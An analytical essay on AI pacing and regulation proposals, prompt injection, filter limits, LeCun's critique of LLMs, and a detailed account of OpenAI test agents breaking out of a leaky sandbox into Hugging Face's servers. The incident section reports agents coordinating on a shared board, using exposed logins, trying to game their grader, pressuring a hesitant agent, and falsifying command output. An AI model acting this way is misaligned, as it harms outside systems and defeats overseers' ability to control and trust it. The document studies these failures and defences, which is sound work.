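Most of these measures concern how a company handles a particular model. Amodei's two essays on pacing are about how quickly the next model should arrive.

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of infected computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

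He saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or significantly deceive anyone, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

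Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR's staff with lasting, employee-like access to a company. They would check how the company trains and runs its models, as well as the finished product. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying the company didn't wait because laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly.

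The second essay, of 30 November 2026, has five principles for legislation, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) both summarise:

- A company must assess the risks before it trains a frontier model or uses one internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government can block training, internal use or release.
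- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who come from the government or from private bodies that it licenses.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.
- An agency sets capability thresholds with safety requirements for each, and blocks models that cross a threshold without meeting them.

The last of these goes well beyond Anthropic's October draft, which would allow a block only for an imminent danger. Amodei also wants federal law to be a floor that states can exceed in most areas, according to passages that thezvi quotes, and he thinks a company that obeys the law should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. The draft and the essay are about six weeks apart and are hard to reconcile on blocking and state law, so legislators may not know which version Anthropic will lobby for.

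Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles voluntarily. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model to improve its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, which Amodei says helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

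The 14-day wait that Amodei offers voluntarily is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to impose. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference. Only the legal proposal, then, roughly fits Amodei's own argument, though he calls the voluntary wait a first small step and may lengthen it.

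Others question whether slowing down is the right remedy. A Noahpinion blog essay about an open letter favouring pacing splits the case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and being able to slow it down is a good way to deal with the danger. The evidence for the first claim is incomplete. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. That is a large effect, but people are still doing part of the work, and Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors alone.

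### Hazard levels and federal examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) is a shorter plan, and the copy on the Washington Sun's website names no author. It starts from the complaint that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The plan would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish a common hazard scale. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own compulsory safeguards.

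The precedents for matching safeguards to risk are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Work at biosafety level 1 needs little more than gloves, a sink and safe working habits. Level 4, for germs such as Ebola, needs sealed rooms and either airtight cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. A laboratory director cannot assign Ebola to level 2, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether one of the company's models is rated Critical.

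The plan leaves the agencies to decide how many levels to have and where to divide them, which is the hardest part of the job. The Energy Department can sort nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, but no agency knows of a comparable quantity in an AI model.

Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models and review the safeguards during development. They would have full access to facilities and models, but their authority would cover only national security, not business decisions or content moderation. The closest precedent is the Pentagon's practice of placing staff in weapons factories. The plan does not make clear what an examiner could do if a company refused to fix a fault.

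Its penalties for military AI are more definite. A defence contractor would have to test its system independently and disclose known risks, gaps in the testing and serious incidents. A company that knowingly concealed a serious risk or recklessly ignored a warning could be liable for the resulting harm. This liability is meant to close a gap in current law, under which protections for makers of conventional weapons can also shield AI companies.

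### Measurements that have to stand up in court

Any legal limit on capability needs a measurement that can hold up in court. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, told Business Standard that Amodei concedes the measures for this kind of blocking are still in development. Until they exist, Desai says, nobody can enforce a threshold. Existing tests can also give conflicting results, as OpenAI's and Irregular's did for Astra, and a judge who saw both might well have declined to block the model.

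Earlier false alarms are another reason for doubt. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) notes that OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of fake news and spam, though the model looks primitive today. Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time.

Amodei's waiting period is a partial answer because it requires an easier measurement. A regulator would need to show only that a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, not that it could cause a catastrophe. A law could also require developers to take precautions until they can rule out the danger, as OpenAI required of itself with Astra. GPT-2 shows the weakness of this second approach, since a company can rarely rule out a danger that nobody has learned to measure. But that false alarm delayed the full model's release by only about nine months. Desai's objection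 is strong against hard limits on capability and much weaker against reporting, audits or a fixed delay.

### Evaluators who depend on the company

Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Checking those claims therefore requires evaluators with access inside the company, but an evaluator who needs the company's money or goodwill has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That condition alone would not stop a company from hiring a more lenient firm next time.

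Hot Air goes further and alleges that Anthropic and people close to it control the whole network of AI evaluators. Its evidence is mainly funding and personal ties, which are good grounds for disclosure and separate funding but do not establish control. Karpf's argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) does not depend on this allegation. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed the rules. Karpf thinks the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, even if he is sincere.

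thezvi is more worried about access. He welcomed the commitment to embedded evaluators, but reports that companies have not given them all the access an employee has, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. He also doubts that an audit achieves much unless something happens when a company fails it.

Bank supervision, Amodei's own example, suggests a way to handle evaluators' funding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, is funded largely by fees from those banks. But it is a government agency, and a bank cannot replace its examiner with a more lenient one. Who appoints and dismisses evaluators probably matters more than who pays them. The November framework does well on this point because its examiners would be federal staff.

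The government would still have to find examiners. Hot Air argues that hardly anyone outside a frontier company has the necessary expertise, which weakens its own demand for distance between examiners and companies. An examiner who hopes to work later for the company they examine also has a conflict of interest, no matter who pays their salary now.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

The Blaze thinks Americans should be suspicious when large companies ask for rules, because those companies can absorb compliance costs and have more influence over common standards. Desai likewise believes American developers want rules as barriers against better and cheaper Chinese models.

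Part of this dispute is about the computing threshold that defines a frontier model. Hot Air quotes a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation sets it at 10^25 training operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The threshold matters less if the financial tests from Anthropic's June framework also apply, because a start-up with neither $500 million in AI revenue nor a $1 billion research budget would then be exempt no matter what model it trained.

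A company just above the threshold has a stronger complaint, because it would have to take on evaluators, risk reports and possible delays all at once while competing with firms that already have departments for this work. Legislators could ease this by phasing in the duties, but a test based on money would still exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

Foreign companies are harder to regulate. A US law could cover every model that a company sells in the United States, as the EU's law does in its own market, but it could not stop anyone from downloading weights that a Chinese laboratory has published. Amodei wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China while seeking an agreement with Beijing, and thezvi agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow time for reasonable precautions. Hot Air disputes the lead, citing an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that China's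 Moonshot AI released in November, scored only 0.6 points below Astra. One index is weak evidence, but if others show a similar gap, the United States has less time to spare than Amodei's plan assumes.

### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to all these rules' focus on the model. In a 2024 essay, "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", they pointed out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords. The words may be the same in both cases, and the harm lies in the link or attachment and the sender's intent. Email providers, browsers and banks have more of this context and can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that governments should concentrate on making society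 more resilient to harm, because efforts to stop dangerous abilities from spreading are likely to fail.

Resilience helps most where the laws are weakest, against open models, foreign developers and companies too small for the rules to cover. Some in the industry make a similar case. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to deal with insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance while AI still gives defenders an advantage. OpenAI sells AI to defenders, so it has an interest in this, but it also asks for security duties on developers. Sunil Gupta of the security company QNu Labs told Business Standard that the foundations of AI security stay exposed as long as agents can reach long-lived passwords and keys.

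A government can both impose duties on developers and invest in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks, and Anthropic's June framework combines the two. How far a government can rely on those defences depends on the danger. A company can often patch its software within days, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months even when everything goes well. Governments can help in the meantime by making DNA suppliers screen their orders, but until such barriers are reliable, safeguards on the model are one of the few ways to stop an attack.

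The argument about context is also weaker for agents that act on their own. No user with hidden intentions was behind the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the model, set the task and switched off some of the safeguards for the test. It was in a much better position than Hugging Face to stop its agents.

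## When safeguards fail, is the design to blame?

Developers usually treat a safeguard's failure as a fault to repair. Critics of the design expect some failures to come back after every repair, because they arise from the way the model works. Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text a model reads, is probably the best example. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify, and people who accept the same facts disagree about its cause.

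### Instructions and data in one channel

An LLM receives the developer's standing rules, the user's request, its own earlier reasoning and the web page it has just opened as a single sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part begins and whose it is, but the labels are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give a user's words more authority than a web page's, but nothing in the network's structure forces it to.

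Telephone engineers once had a similar problem. The American long-distance network carried its control tones on the same line as callers' voices, and some callers learned to imitate the tones and phone for free. The companies ended this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Programmers did much the same for databases, which can now receive commands and data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in "Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)" (2025) that LLMs have no equivalent fix and may never have one.

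Separating instructions from data is difficult because an LLM is useful when it acts on the meaning of what it reads. If someone asks an agent to deal with the requests in her inbox, the emails are both data and instructions. The agent has to judge which requests she would want it to carry out, and it can get this wrong.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell looked for the cause inside several models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. They used probes, small programs that read a model's activations, to find out who the model takes to be the source of a piece of text. They found that models rely much more on style than on the labels that mark a text's source. When a passage resembled a model's own reasoning and had no labels, the probes rated it as the model's reasoning at 83% on average. When a label correctly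 marked the passage as the user's, the rating was 85%. If the label had determined the rating, the second figure should have been close to zero.

This matters for security because the developer controls the labels but not the style of the text, which is up to whoever writes it. According to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, the researchers first attacked OpenAI's models and later saw similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argue, according to the report, that nobody can make LLMs fully secure. Ye himself puts it more cautiously, seeing "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", reads the paper as confirming that models cannot reliably tell privileged text from untrusted text.

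The experiments support the narrower claim that today's models confuse the sources of text for a reason researchers can identify. They cannot rule out that a future model will do better. In *ASIDE*, Zverev and colleagues (2025) changed how a transformer represents data, so that every token is marked as data instead of only the edges of a passage. Their models separated instructions from data better, though they were much smaller than frontier models. So the confusion may be a fault in the architecture in the strict sense and still be partly repairable without abandoning LLMs.

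### A mathematical limit on filters

A filter might catch what the model misses, but it has limits too. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no efficient filter on requests can reliably tell harmful ones from harmless ones. They proved a similar result for filters on answers in one setting.

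The proof relies on a type of assumption common in cryptography, that some puzzles take at least a certain amount of work however clever the solver is. It also assumes that the filter does less computing than the model it protects. Companies usually choose such filters because a filter that reads every conversation must be cheap to run. A request can then have a meaning that the model has enough computing power to recover but the filter does not.

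The theorem shows that such cases exist, which rules out a general guarantee that a filter with less computing power than the model can make it safe. It does not estimate how often a real attacker would succeed against ChatGPT. A filter could also block everything it cannot decipher, though it would then block some harmless requests. The theorem covers only filters that work from outside the model, so it does not seem to apply to OpenAI's classifier, which reads activations. Its assumption also would not hold for a checking model with as much computing power as the main one.

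### Limiting the damage

Security engineers often assume that one part of a system will fail and design the rest so that the failure does little harm. For example, if an agent can read email but not send it, a planted instruction can still mislead the agent but cannot make it forward the user's files to a stranger.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) took this further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their system, CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks at each step where data may go. Planted text can distort the second model's output, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The protected system completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one.

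Seven percentage points is a small loss for that much protection. But someone has to write the rules about data, and the method works best when a model can plan the whole task before it reads anything. It suits a travel booking better than an open-ended investigation, where each document may change what the agent should do next.

Better training also helps. Princeton Engineering's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* describes research that found safety training mostly shaped the first few words of an answer. When the researchers extended the training to later words, models could recover after starting to comply with a harmful request. The extended training made the models somewhat less useful, and the researchers called the method necessary but insufficient.

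These safeguards don't eliminate the risk. Whether that makes the design unacceptable depends on how it is used. A company can tolerate an agent that is occasionally fooled if it only drafts replies for a person to check, but not if it controls a power station. Cui advises organisations to expect that anything an agent does could be unsafe. The approach also relies on the surrounding software to contain the model when it goes wrong, which OpenAI's software failed to do.

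### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must use one specified flaw to attack a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, or flag, as proof. As testers often do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

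Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the prototype for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release it.

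The agents had no direct internet access, and each was meant to work alone. But they could all install software from a shared store inside OpenAI's network, and the store could reach the internet. On 8 July an agent stuck on its task began leaving messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some exploited previously unknown flaws in the store to get online, and on 10 July one found 14 working Hugging Face logins that someone had exposed in public. Over the next three days, agents used these logins and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours.

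The attack was also unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the automated grader did not check how an agent had obtained a flag. Within hours of the first messages, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, and they could have submitted those flags and passed. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI describes the break-in as a search for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the grader.

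OpenAI had plenty of warning. Agents had left notes for each other in the store since 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the messages, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about, rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), based on OpenAI's own account, that the company had failed to act on several signs.

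OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it covered only about a week in July. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on Sol to analyse it, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

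### Bad isolation, bad training or too many agents

Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, blames poor isolation and called the sandbox "very badly engineered", according to The Indian Express (2026). He objects to saying that models "escape" or "lie" when the harm comes from how humans built and deployed them. LeCun also sees such incidents as engineering failures.

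Much of OpenAI's own report supports McGraw. The agents didn't need to hack anything to create the first message board in May, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them write files to the store. The sandbox was not very isolated, since every agent in it could write to a service connected to the internet.

Still, bad isolation explains how the agents got out better than it explains why so many tried. On 8 May, two months before the break-in, OpenAI gave an agent an ordinary spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried to break through the store to get them, though nobody had asked it to hack anything.

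Other companies have had similar trouble:

- Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency.
- Meta has had a comparable case, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster that relayed a Politico article.
- Google is presumably among the "major AI companies" at which METR documented dozens of further incidents, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports, though the article does not single it out.

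These cases could mean that every company builds poor sandboxes, that they all train models in ways that encourage this behaviour, or both.

OpenAI thinks training contributed. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It used a flaw to copy the hidden original and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the prototype, it found that agents probed their surroundings more as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

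This is good evidence that the habits existed before the test. It is weaker evidence that rewards caused the break-in, because OpenAI did not train a comparison model without those rewards and says only that they "may have contributed". Wijk and colleagues could not check the claim because the effects of training were outside their scope. The explanation also overlaps with McGraw's. OpenAI trained the prototype during the weeks when the leaky store let agents exchange notes and get online, so a better sandbox in May might have kept the model from learning some of these habits. That is an inference, but it suggests that isolation matters during training as well as during tests.

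Russell is most worried about the number of agents. In the Politico interview that Antena 3 relayed, he pointed out that about a thousand communicating agents had produced behaviour that no single agent could have produced. Wijk and colleagues found several examples. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had worked on something that came from it, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing because the results might help the rest, which a lone agent would have no reason to do.

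The group also changed what individual agents did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

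Large numbers of agents also make rare behaviour likely. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of starting a message board, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one would do so. Testing a few hundred agents individually would probably not reveal this behaviour. However, Wijk and colleagues caution that the agents often hindered one another and that they could not tell how much the cooperation helped.

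These explanations are mostly compatible. In the Breakthrough Journal, two writers who disclaim any special knowledge of AI combine most of them. They say that agents learned bad tactics in training, and that impossible tasks, huge computing budgets, a poor sandbox and missing safeguards made matters worse. The practical disagreement is over which of these to change.

### Would the remedies have prevented it?

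Better isolation would very probably have prevented this break-in, because the agents reached Hugging Face through the store. This is an inference, since nobody has rerun the events without the store, but a fairly safe one. OpenAI removed the store from the research environment after the incident. Removing the connection is much safer than patching it. In early July, OpenAI had blocked only the flaws it knew about, and about a day after testing resumed, agents had found another way online. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

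OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the problem. It says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI tested the monitor retrospectively, after improving it with the incident in mind. An alert also only helps if someone acts on it, and on 27 June people saw an alert and let the test continue.

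The records a monitor would read may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the output of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small trials. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders finally see. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Fortunately, the agents mostly left their written reasoning unaltered, and it was often very frank.

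In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If a hundredfold cut applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain. Those seven might never have formed a group, or one of them might still have found the logins. The experiment doesn't show which would have happened.

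Changing the training might have worked, but there is less evidence for it. OpenAI now wants to reward agents for stopping or for reporting that a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. This addresses the apparent motive, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI could have left these tasks out, since ExploitGym's creators had already estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible. That would probably have prevented most of the activity in July, but the spreadsheet agent's case shows that ordinary work can also contain impossible tasks.

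Training would also have to work extremely well. The agents' instructions already told them to use only the specified flaw, and they worked hard to get around this restriction. With tens of thousands of agents, even a very low rate of disobedience means some will disobey, and one message can recruit others. We can infer that training would have reduced the number of attackers, but we can only guess that it would have reduced it to zero.

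A non-agentic system by definition answers questions but takes no actions, so it could not have broken into anything. But using one would have made the test pointless, because OpenAI was trying to find out how well its agents could hack. The protection also lasts only until someone connects the system to tools. Replacing the LLM with a different kind of network would not obviously have helped if that network was also an agent that OpenAI rewarded for passing tests it could not pass honestly.

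If OpenAI had never built the prototype, the events of July could not have happened as they did. It is unclear whether something similar would have happened with Sol alone. Sol agents repeated one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private data, but they made up only a small part of the group and had the prototype's discoveries to work from. A halt would also have had to cover development inside companies, not just releases, because OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, which did most of the damage.

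## LeCun's objection: text prediction cannot be controlled

Yann LeCun blames the break-in at Hugging Face on badly built sandboxes, but he is also one of the harshest critics of LLMs, the kind of model the sandboxes held. He argues that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and understand too little about the physical world. He also argues that nobody can guarantee their behaviour, because they write one token at a time and no amount of training can prepare them for every prompt.

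Either claim could be true without the other. If nobody can guarantee what LLMs do and they become as capable as people, the world has a serious problem. If they stay limited, they are more like an unreliable appliance. LeCun's relaxed view of the danger depends heavily on his first claim, that they will stay limited.

### Errors that accumulate

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, expressed the claim about behaviour as a formula. Each time an LLM picks a token, there is some probability e that the token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

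(1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong (e = 0.01), the probability that a 100-token answer is correct is 0.99^100, or 37%. At 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.004%. LeCun writes on his slide that LLMs "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token carries the same independent risk and that the model never recovers from an error. In practice, the risk varies widely between tokens. Almost any model can finish the word "because" after starting it, whereas choosing the wrong method at the start of a proof may ruin everything after it. If only 10 of the 100 tokens carry the 1% risk and the others carry none, about 90% of answers are correct.

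Recovery matters even more. Today's models often recheck their reasoning, and agents can run their code and fix what fails. Suppose that at each token, a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on track. The probability of being on track then settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the answer gets. The steep decline LeCun predicts appears only if the chance of recovery is close to zero.

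Something like his formula may still describe long tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and reports each model's time horizon, the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in "Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?" (2025) that METR's data roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. If so, a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

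But e has fallen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, released in 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. On Ord's model, the chance of failure per minute fell by a factor of more than 250 in about three years, without the major redesign that LeCun thought necessary.

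LeCun has a better argument for the same claim. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024, he said developers can train a model to behave well on the questions most people ask, but there are far too many possible prompts to cover them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different 20-token prompts. In his lecture, LeCun put the training data of an LLM at about 10^13 tokens.

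Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and a model can answer a prompt well without having seen it before, just as a child can add two numbers she has never added. But attackers look for the prompts that a model handles badly. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that a program could find strings of near-nonsense that made several companies' models comply with harmful requests when added to them. The AI Security Institute has also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. LeCun therefore has good grounds for saying that training cannot guarantee good behaviour. His slide goes further and calls LLMs "not controllable", which doesn't follow, since a system without a guarantee may still fail rarely enough for many uses.

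### Whether LLMs are a dead end

LeCun's first claim starts from a difference between text and video. An LLM can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list everything that might appear in the next second of a video. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he says this is why predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, and why no robot can yet do what a 10-year-old can do without training.

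LeCun also compares how much data children and LLMs learn from. In early 2024, in TIME's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much as an LLM is trained on. By 2026 he claimed only that a child had seen about as much data as the largest LLMs are trained on, around 10^14 bytes, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). Either figure suggests that children learn physics from a kind of data that LLMs mostly lack. But as TIME's interviewer objected, text also contains humanity's recorded knowledge, which no four-year-old has.

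The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI* describes a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind who defended LLMs. Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule produced complicated organisms. He pointed out that LLMs solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and he saw no sign that models were ceasing to improve as they got larger.

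LeCun's list of what LLMs can't do has become shorter. In 2023 he said that AI models could not plan or really reason, as Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* (2023) reported. In his 2024 lecture, he said LLMs were weak at mathematics and at using tools such as search engines and calculators. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he accepted that LLMs are smart in coding and mathematics and can even invent a little in those fields. He explained that reasoning in both fields happens largely in the language itself, and that a computer can check the result.

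That explanation is reasonable, and it makes METR's results less damaging to him, because most of METR's tasks involve software. The results still count against his earlier statements about planning. METR found that, about half the time, Claude Opus 4.6 could finish work that would take a programmer 12 hours, and a model can hardly do that without some kind of plan.

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test for LeCun's present view because it involves neither coding nor mathematics. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released it in March 2026. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player must experiment to find out what each action does and how to win. People can solve all of them. The best frontier model scored 0.5% at release, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

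*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day in September because it was tested with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines how much it can see of what happened earlier. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's limited working text.

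The lower score is the one to compare with other models, and even that score is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs can't learn how an unfamiliar environment works. The 37-point gap is harder to interpret. It fits LeCun's long-standing claim that LLMs lack persistent memory, since Astra did much worse with less help in keeping track of the past. But that help came from ordinary software and didn't require a new kind of network. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and the games in its test are far simpler and tidier than a kitchen.

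These results do not refute LeCun's expectation that LLMs will fail in robots and industrial machinery. He has also made testable forecasts. In October 2025 he said that existing LLMs would be obsolete within five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Yann LeCun*. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports that he expects the industry to recognise the change by early 2027.

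Human-level intelligence may be the wrong standard for frontier risk, though. OpenAI's agents broke into 41 servers even though they couldn't load a dishwasher. LeCun treats coding as an exception, but it is also the ability a hacker needs most.

### Planning within fixed limits

LeCun calls his alternative objective-driven AI, and set it out in a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". Its central part is a world model, which he described in a lecture at Brown University as taking the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicting the resulting state (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

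The system first turns what its cameras or other sensors detect into a description of the present state. It then imagines a sequence of actions and uses the world model to predict the state after each one. Two kinds of cost score these predictions. The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail costs, which designers fix in advance, measure how dangerous each state is along the way. For a plan with T steps, the total is

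C(s_T) + G(s_1) + G(s_2) + … + G(s_T)

where s_t is the predicted state after step t, C is the task cost and G is the sum of the guardrail costs. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total and carries it out.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a box, and a worker is walking across its path. The task cost is one point per second of delay, up to 100 for not delivering the box. The guardrail adds 10 points for every percentage point of predicted risk that the robot will hit the worker.

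| Plan | Task cost | Predicted risk of a collision | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 20 | 5% | 50 | 70 |
| Wait, then cross | 30 | 0.1% | 1 | 31 |
| Stay where it is | 100 | 0% | 0 | 100 |

The robot waits and then crosses. If the designers had set the penalty at one point per percentage point of risk, crossing at once would total 25 points and waiting 30.1, so the robot would cross in front of the worker. If they had set it at 10,000, staying put would have the lowest total, and the robot would never deliver anything while someone was nearby.

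Engineers already control chemical plants and other machinery in much this way, using a method called model predictive control. LeCun wants to extend it to systems that learn their own world models and plan at several levels. For a trip from New York University to Paris, the highest level would try to reduce the distance to Paris and so set the airport as a subgoal. A lower level would plan how to reach the airport, perhaps by finding a taxi. Guardrails would apply at every level.

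In LeCun's design, the calculation includes the guardrail costs every time the system acts, whatever the user has typed, whereas an unusual prompt can get around refusal training. He describes such a system as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

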